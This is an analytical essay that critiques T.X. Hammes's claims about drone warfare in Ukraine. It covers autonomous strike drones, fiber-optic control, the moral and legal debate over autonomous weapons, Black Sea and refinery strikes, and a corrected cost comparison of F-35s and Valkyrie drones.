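The Russian evidence is more substantial. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025, Ukrainian troops near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets. A captured drone shows what it was built to do, but not how often it has done it. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article for The Moscow Times, reports that on July 6, 2026, a drone with no connection to its operator chose targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians.

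Then, on December 2, 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. An analyst whom Kryzhanivska cites says Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight over 48 hours, and he thinks it was using Kyiv as a test range. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, said electronic warfare could not bring the drones down or redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

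Hammes's claim was therefore premature in January 2024, when few weapons beyond prototypes could have matched his description. By the end of 2026 he was partly right. Russia had weapons of the kind he meant and was using them on cities, but people still did most of the flying at the front. That may change, as Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

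### A cable in place of the radio

Since 2024 both armies have also flown FPV drones controlled through fiber-optic cable. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fiber behind it, and the fiber carries the video and the commands. The enemy has no radio signal to jam or trace, and the pilot sees a clear picture all the way to the target.

Cable-controlled drones are a problem for Hammes's inference from jamming to autonomy. Jamming shows that a weapon shouldn't depend on a radio link, but a cable solves that problem and keeps the pilot, so the weapon doesn't have to choose its own targets. In late 2023, Hammes noted that Ukrainian pilots were flying lower and looking for gaps in the jamming, and that engineers were adding autonomy. He called full autonomy "the logical conclusion" of this contest. Within a year or so, cable control had become one of the most successful answers to jamming.

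Controlling drones by cable has limits, so part of Hammes's case for autonomy still holds. The cable typically reaches ten or twenty kilometers, and its weight reduces what the drone can carry. It can also snag on trees or break. Each drone still needs a pilot, so cable doesn't make it easier to control thousands of drones in a single attack.

Simpler fixes handle much of the rest. To hit a refinery or a bridge far behind the lines, a drone needs good navigation and perhaps a way to recognize the target, but a planner can choose that target days before. To hit a tank that a pilot has already seen, the drone only needs to finish the approach on its own. Jamming makes machine selection necessary mainly when the target is moving and beyond the reach of a cable, and nobody can keep a radio link to the drone. Those cases are important because they include air defense launchers and supply trucks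 well behind the front, but they are much narrower than the general rule that Hammes drew.

### Autonomy as a moral duty

Hammes thinks that autonomous weapons are morally required as well as useful. His argument in *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, published by the Atlantic Council in November 2023, runs roughly as follows:

1. In a major war, armies will soon use thousands of drones at once.
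2. Because of jamming and the limited number of pilots, only autonomous drones can fight on that scale.
3. It is deeply wrong to send citizens to war without the weapons to win, and doing so will cost many lives, civilian ones included.
4. Democracies must therefore develop autonomous weapons, field them and, if necessary, use them.

Hammes makes one exception, for US missions that hunted individuals with drones. Analysts had days or weeks to study each case, and senior officers usually consulted lawyers before deciding. He says refusing autonomous weapons for such missions was right and still is.

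The second step of the argument is the weak one, for the reasons already given. If piloted drones on cables, or drones that finish an attack on a target a person chose, can do most of what autonomous weapons would be used for, then the duty to arm soldiers properly is a duty to buy those drones. The argument is strongest in a war where those drones have failed and an autonomous weapon would clearly save a country from defeat.

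Hammes also argues that autonomous weapons are not new. The American Captor mine of 1979 sits on the seabed and launches a torpedo when its sensors detect the right kind of target. More than ten countries operate the Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds targets by their electromagnetic signals. These are real precedents, but submarines and military radars are rarely mistaken for anything else and seldom have civilians beside them. Soldiers in a town are much harder to identify and to attack without harming civilians. Most countries have banned his other precedent, the ordinary landmine, because of what it does to civilians. He replies that bans don't last, citing a medieval pope's ban on crossbows and the naval treaty of the 1920s. He leaves out the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which has held.

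### Responsibility and systematic killing

The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked who will explain an attack on civilians by an autonomous weapon. Hammes answers that, as now, it will be the operator who activated the weapon and the commander who gave the order. This is a good answer when someone releases such weapons over a crowded city, but it works less well when a commander takes sensible care and the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The commander didn't intend to attack civilians and may have been unable to foresee it, so it is hard to find anyone guilty of a crime. Mako lists others who might share the blame, including the engineers, the manufacturer and the state.

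Mako also points to the practical difficulty that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. At Chasiv Yar, by Kokhanovskyy's account, the unit that launched the drones had to go and look for what they had hit. An investigator arriving months later would have much less evidence.

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz make a different objection in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They dispute the claim, often made by defenders of autonomous weapons, that machines will kill more humanely because they feel no anger or fear, arguing that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and dispassionate. That killing depended on treating people as items in a category, and it dulled the moral sense of those who carried it out. They argue that autonomous weapons encourage both, since software has to reduce a person to a set of features, and its operators approve a process without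 having to consider anyone in particular.

The closest Hammes comes to a reply is his answer to the charge that these weapons violate human dignity. He can't see why death by machine is less dignified than death at the hands of a tired, angry or prejudiced soldier. This is a fair point about victims, but it doesn't address the worry about what happens to the people doing the killing, who lose the chance to hesitate. He could add that gunners have shelled people they never saw for over a century. Renic and Schwarz would then have to explain why autonomy is worse. Their best answer is probably that a gun crew can still refuse an order or cease fire, whereas nobody can call back a swarm that has cut its communication links.

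### Telling soldiers from civilians

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to hold back if the likely harm to civilians is excessive. Software still makes mistakes in telling civilians from combatants. An expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes keeping a human in control as a safety measure, because systems have misclassified objects.

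Hammes replies that a smart mine, which tries to tell combatants from others, is less likely to hurt civilians than an old one that doesn't. That is probably true, but an autonomous drone would often replace a piloted one, whose pilot can look through a camera and call off the attack. Even on a front that civilians have left, the pilot may need to notice that a soldier is surrendering. A captured Russian soldier whom CSIS quotes in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said he saw only drones, and no Ukrainians, until he surrendered. It is a crime to attack a soldier who is surrendering, so an autonomous drone would have to recognize an attempt to surrender.

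Petraeus and Flanagan suggest that commanders write limits into the software. A drone might be allowed to strike armored vehicles in a certain corridor but need a person's approval within 500 meters of a school or hospital. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can give that approval, so the rule protects the school or hospital only if the drone holds its fire. Russia seems to have chosen the opposite for its drones over Kyiv. According to the Ukrainian site Vlasti.net (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report, Beskrestnov said that when jamming disrupts these drones, some keep searching for a target until they run out of fuel and others strike wherever they are.

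In 2014, Hammes warned that autonomous drones would at first favor less advanced forces, because their targeting problem was simpler. An insurgent group with no aircraft or armored vehicles can program its drones to attack any they find. He expected "the non-state or less ethical state" to field such weapons first, because higher standards would hold Western armies back. That warning fits Russia's attacks on Kyiv better than anything he wrote about autonomy in 2023, but it also poses a problem for his moral argument. A democracy that keeps its standards will gain less from autonomous weapons than an enemy that has no standards, and if it lowers them to keep up, it loses much of its claim to be making the moral choice.

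## Long-range and naval drones, and what NATO and the United States should buy

Ukraine has attacked Russian oil plants and air bases with long-range drones for years, and Hammes uses the results to judge what armed forces should buy. In the 2024 interview with Outzen, his main advice to the United States and its friends was to shift their focus from platforms to weapons. He also said naval drones had pushed back the Russian fleet in the Black Sea and restored Ukraine's export routes.

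### Refineries and airfields

Hammes noted in his 2023 brief that Ukraine had attacked airfields deep inside Russia with old Soviet reconnaissance drones. He thought this was a bad sign for crewed aircraft, which need large bases that any enemy can find. Ukraine's long-range drones have improved a great deal since. By 2025, according to Hammes, Ukraine was building 100 FP-1 drones a day that could fly 1,600 kilometers and carry up to 120 kilograms. That is a small payload for a bomb, but he argues that a drone often needs to bring only the detonator, because the fuel tanks or ammunition stores it hits will explode.

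Ukraine's most damaging attack on airfields, in June 2025, used drones with a very short range. Agents hid the drones in trucks, parked the trucks near several Russian air bases and launched the drones at bombers on the ground. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20, with perhaps ten destroyed. Even ten is a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds most of these types.

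Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil has become much larger. Zoria (2026), in *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November*, reports attacks in November 2026 on refineries from the Rostov region in the south to Perm in the Urals. Industry sources quoted in *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, estimated that refining had fallen by 45 percent since late October, from over 700,000 metric tons of crude a day to about 400,000. A week later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026) reported the 20-year low, citing Bloomberg.

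The 45 percent figure is somewhat inflated because the comparison starts after the refineries had had time to recover. President Trump had announced an energy ceasefire on October 11, and although neither side acknowledged it, Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks. The same sources put November's average above 500,000 tons a day, only 5 to 10 percent below September and October. That implies roughly 540,000 tons a day for those two months, and a fall from that level to 400,000 is about a quarter.

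The rebound in October also suggests Russia can get refineries running again within weeks, so Ukraine has to keep hitting them. This supports Hammes's preference for weapons a country can build by the hundred, but it means the strikes gain Ukraine time and cost Russia money without deciding the war.

### Missiles and drones in the Black Sea

Russia began the invasion with about 49 warships and seven submarines in the Black Sea, according to Smart and Pfarrer's *Ukraine Defeated Putin's Black Sea Fleet* (2026). Ukraine scuttled its only frigate to prevent Russia from capturing it. Smart and Pfarrer estimate that by September 2026 Ukraine had destroyed or badly damaged about 30 percent of the Russian fleet and driven the rest from the western Black Sea.

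In a January 2024 interview, Hammes credited naval drones, which Ukraine had developed from nothing in less than a year. Missiles, however, had done most of the serious damage by then. Ukrainian missiles sank the flagship Moskva in April 2022. In September 2023, Ukrainian aircraft fired British and French cruise missiles that wrecked a submarine and a landing ship in dock at Sevastopol, and later that month hit the fleet's headquarters. Ukraine had already opened its new export route in August, before these strikes. Naval drones had damaged several ships before the interview, but they did not sink the missile corvette Ivanovets, the first of the best-known ships they hit, until a few days after it.

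Naval drones were only part of the reason the route reopened. Missiles had already made it dangerous for Russian ships to approach the Ukrainian coast, and the route continued through the waters of Romania and Bulgaria, both NATO members. The drones extended the danger across the rest of the sea, as far as Novorossiysk, where much of the Russian fleet had taken refuge. Smart and Pfarrer also credit both missiles and drones.

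More recent attacks combine so many weapons that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In August 2026, Ukraine's General Staff announced that a combined strike on Novorossiysk that included jet-powered drones had hit four warships, BlackSeaNews reported. By July, Ukrainian drone units had also attacked more than 180 Russian vessels near Crimea to try to cut the peninsula's supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Ukrainian drones hunt Russian ships in Black Sea* (2026).

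Ukraine has denied Russia much of the Black Sea without gaining control of it, and Russia has responded by stepping up its attacks on Ukrainian ports. Both sides mostly left civilian ships alone until July 2026, when they began attacking them (Korshak 2026, *Black Sea Naval War Hots Up as Russia, Ukraine Trade Fiery Attacks*). The export route that Hammes praised is therefore still exposed to attack.

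### Striking deep and holding the front

In 2024, Hammes conceded that long-range strikes strengthen the offense at the operational level. That fits poorly with his view that movement exposes an attacker to detection. Long-range drones move for hours, and defenders detect and shoot down most of them. His 2023 brief cited Ukraine's claim that it was stopping 80 percent of Russian drones and missiles. But a large attack can succeed despite such losses. Russia launched about 800 drones in one attack in September 2025, and if Ukraine had stopped 80 percent of them, 160 would still have got through.

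Soldiers and tanks are much harder to replace. Hammes's argument therefore works best as a claim that moving people and expensive machines within the enemy's reach now brings heavy losses, while sending a drone is still cheap. Refineries and airfields can't hide, so being on the defender's side gives them no advantage. Hammes came close to this position in 2025, when he wrote that the tactical advantage was shifting to the defense even as fixed facilities became more vulnerable.

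The two levels are connected, however, because troops in a trench need fuel, ammunition and drones from the rear. An attacker who cuts off those supplies might break a front that it could not break directly. Hammes saw no sign of this in 2025. He thought each side was trying to exhaust the other, which he says is how wars between healthy major powers have ended since 1750. Slow exhaustion is compatible with defense dominance in battle, but it fits less well with his 2023 claim that the advantage in the air was also moving to the defense. The claim is true of crewed aircraft, which rarely cross the front, but much less true of the drones and missiles that have taken over their work.

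### What an F-35 costs in drones

Hammes told Outzen that the price of F-35 fighters shows why the United States should buy differently. He compared them with the Valkyrie, an American jet drone that he priced at $4 million. An F-35 costs nearly $140 million and is expected to fly 8,000 hours at $30,000 an hour, and he concluded that operating and maintaining it could cost over $360 million. Only 28 percent of F-35s could perform all their assigned missions, so he said an air force needs nearly four to be sure of having one that can. Those would cost $1.4 billion, enough to buy hundreds of Valkyries.

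The operating cost Hammes gives is wrong, since 8,000 hours at $30,000 an hour is $240 million. Adding the purchase price gives $380 million, so he may have reported a rough lifetime total for the aircraft as the operating cost.

Multiplying by four is a bigger mistake, because the $240 million pays for flight hours, and four F-35s that each fly 8,000 hours provide 32,000 hours of flying. An air force with an unreliable fleet has to buy extra aircraft to get one aircraft's worth of flying, but it doesn't have to pay for the same flight hours four times.

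| What the money covers | Cost | Valkyries at $4 million each |
|---|---|---|
| One F-35, purchase only | $140 million | 35 |
| One F-35 and 8,000 flight hours | $380 million | 95 |
| Two F-35s sharing 8,000 flight hours | $520 million | 130 |
| Four F-35s sharing 8,000 flight hours | $800 million | 200 |
| Hammes's total | $1.4 billion | 350 |

Only the first row compares the same costs for both aircraft. The others compare the cost of buying and flying an F-35 with only the purchase price of a Valkyrie. Hammes gives no operating cost or readiness rate for the drone. If its operating costs were as large in proportion to its price as the F-35's, the ratio for one aircraft would fall from 95 back to 35. The drone's operating costs might be proportionally lower, because nobody has to fly it every week to keep a pilot in practice.

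Hammes's 2025 brief uses the same method with different figures. It divides the F-35 program's lifetime cost of $2.1 trillion by 2,456 aircraft to get $855 million each, which Hammes says would buy 170 Valkyries. That is about $5 million per drone, again with nothing for upkeep. The $2.1 trillion also covers costs to 2088 and includes decades of expected inflation. Hammes says drones and missiles have no operating costs because they are consumable munitions, but militaries still have to pay to store, guard and test them.

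That still leaves a large ratio of about 35 Valkyries to one F-35, or 27 to one at the F-35A's 2020 price of $110 million, which Hammes also cites. Whether 35 Valkyries are more useful than one F-35 depends on the mission.

### Missiles in shipping containers

In *The Melian's Revenge*, a 2019 Atlantic Council paper, Hammes discussed how new technology could strengthen NATO's flank. The title refers to Melos, a small island that Athens conquered in the Peloponnesian War after warning its people that the weak suffer what they must. In 2023 he added that the United States and its allies are "essentially on the defense in both Europe and Asia", so weapons that help defenders should help them.

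That is true only if the allies can hold their ground from the start. If Russia quickly seized part of a Baltic country, NATO would have to attack to recover it. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes NATO as preparing its leading forces for a "reclamation battle" in 2028. It warns against assuming that these forces should copy Ukrainian units whose job is to wear the Russians down from defensive positions. If Hammes is right that defenders have the advantage, NATO would suffer extremely heavy losses in such a battle, which is a good reason to put cheap defensive weapons in the Baltic countries beforehand.

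In a 2025 brief published by the Stimson Center, Hammes recommends that the United States put drones and missiles in ordinary shipping containers. So many identical containers are in use that an enemy would struggle to find the armed ones, and a crew can fire within 15 minutes of opening the doors. The containers can travel by truck, train or ship.

Hammes's most detailed proposal is a "missile merchant", a used container ship that the Navy would arm. A suitable five-year-old ship cost about $40 million in 2023. He allows $10 million for conversion and $80 million for missiles, enough for 40 Tomahawks, and suggests filling spare containers with dirt as armor. The $130 million total is about an eighth of the projected price of a Constellation-class frigate, whose program the Navy has since cut short. That is a good price for firepower, but a frigate also hunts submarines and defends other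 ships, and a missile merchant would need much more equipment to do either.

The law also reduces the value of the disguise. Hammes correctly says that a country may turn a merchant ship into a warship if a commissioned officer commands it, the crew is under military discipline and the ship carries the external marks of a warship. Those marks stop it from hiding among civilian traffic. If navies left them off, their enemies would have a reason to fire on any container ship they saw.

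Hammes blames the slow pace of change on an "iron triangle" of defense contractors, the Pentagon and Congress, each with an interest in keeping current systems. Companies in 45 states help make the F-35. When the Navy tried to save money for newer weapons by not refueling the carrier Harry S. Truman, Congress reversed the decision. He also thinks military officers are conservative as a group. This plausibly explains why the Pentagon would keep buying a bad weapon, but Congress would protect the same jobs if the weapon were good. The companies that make cheap drones have interests of their own, and many of the low prices in his brief are their projections, though he admits that the real costs will be higher.

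### Distance, warheads and interceptors

The FPV drones that have done most of the killing in Ukraine cost about $400 each and fly 10 to 15 kilometers. Guam, a major American base in the Pacific, is about 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan. The Valkyrie drone could cover that distance, but it costs 10,000 times as much as an FPV drone, so drones lose much of their price advantage at Pacific distances.

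Hammes, who wrote about the region in *An Affordable Defense of Asia* (2020), would shorten the distance by hiding containers on the islands near China before a war. He also points out that distance is a problem for the F-35, which needs tankers and airfields. An earlier Stimson Center study found that China could close American and Japanese air bases for up to a month with only part of its missile force. The vulnerability of these bases is his best argument about the Pacific, because it holds even if drones aren't cheap.

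The small size of drone warheads is a harder limitation to overcome. They are effective against fuel, ammunition and parked aircraft, but much less effective against concrete and steel. In January 2024, Hammes complained that the bridge from Russia to Crimea should already be down, and he criticized the Biden administration for withholding long-range weapons. Ukraine had plenty of drones by then, so he was in effect admitting that it also needed more powerful weapons.

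Defenses are improving too. Yemen's Houthi rebels attacked American warships more than 170 times between October 2023 and March 2025 without hitting one. Hammes emphasizes that the United States spent about $1 billion protecting ships in the Red Sea, far more than the Houthis spent attacking them, and that it stopped bombing the Houthis while they were still firing. He is right about the expense, but the Houthis' failure to hit a warship is evidence against his view that surface warships are fragile, though China could fire far more missiles at once than the Houthis did.

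Both armies in Ukraine now use drones as a cheaper way to bring down other drones, and several countries are working on lasers and microwave weapons. Hammes expects lasers and microwave weapons to favor the defender, who can draw power from the national grid. If he is right, they would support his theory of defense dominance but reduce the usefulness of the cheap strike weapons he wants to buy.

### "We wouldn't fight that way"

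Many American officers think the war has only limited lessons for them. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Future of War*, they argue that the United States and its allies would use large stocks of advanced weapons in a major war that they never gave Ukraine. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* attributes a related view to the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who accepts that drones have revolutionized close combat in Ukraine but thinks this is because the front is static. Drones are probably also part of the reason the front has stayed static, so his explanation is incomplete.

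James Andreasen replied in November 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) argues that the US Army has to demonstrate its superior maneuver before relying on it, and that it failed to do so at Combined Resolve, the April and May exercise in Germany that Burke mentioned. He had helped arrange for Ukrainian drone crews to join the opposing force. About 3,500 Americans took part, mostly from an armored brigade. The Ukrainians spotted moving vehicles within minutes, partly from the dust they raised. Simulated strikes then eliminated the brigade, and the controllers had to return vehicles to the exercise so that it could continue. Andreasen gives most of the credit to how the crews shared information through Delta, rather than to any particular drone.

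He had expected the Americans to lose and hoped that a defeat would push the Army to buy drones faster, so he is hardly a neutral witness. Watson (2026), a company commander on the losing side, says in *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened* that reports of a "drubbing" left out what his soldiers achieved and learned. They entered a 14-by-27-kilometer training area through its only gate, with Ukrainian drones already overhead, and they lacked the counter-drone equipment they wanted. Andreasen says the brigade had the standard equipment. Both may be right, which would mean the standard equipment was inadequate.

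The Americans became better at concealment, dispersal and electronic warfare, according to Gökmen (2026), in *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise*. When the Ukrainian crews later changed sides and helped them attack, the Americans did noticeably better, according to Vlasti.net's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. This supports Hammes's view that drones are valuable, but not his view that defense is dominant, because the same crews were useful to the attacker.

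A year earlier, Ukrainian drone crews had also reportedly beaten NATO battalions in the Hedgehog exercise in Estonia. These results undermine the idea that good training alone can protect a Western army. They are much weaker evidence about air power, since an exercise on a small range can't show what weeks of bombing would do to an enemy's drone factories, headquarters and supply lines.

### What the allies are buying

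Hammes reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon was spending only about $500 million on drones, or 0.05 percent of its budget. He cited a commission that wanted to move up to 15 percent of the budget, 300 times that share, from older systems to new technology. The $500 million appears to be a narrow count, because his own brief notes that the Navy alone had requested $1.7 billion for autonomous surface vessels and $730 million for underwater ones.

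The U.S. Army planned to give every squad unmanned systems by the end of 2026, according to *How Ukraine's Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite Its Battle Doctrine* (2025). Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll wanted leaner tank battalions positioned further back, with drones ahead to find threats. This resembles the hedge that Hammes recommended in 2014 more than the large shift he wants now. The Dutch navy has made a similar compromise by ordering two 550-ton ships, each with a crew of nine, to carry extra air defense missiles in containers for its existing frigates.

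Ukraine still wants some expensive weapons. Curtis Buzzard, a retired general who led the American and NATO commands supporting Ukraine, thinks the allies should learn from the war much faster. But Buzzard (2026), in *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, also describes a shortage of Patriots, the American air defense missiles that Ukraine relies on to protect its cities from ballistic missiles. Hammes prices the latest type at $3.4 million each. Ukraine is trying to develop its own interceptors but will depend on Patriots until it succeeds.
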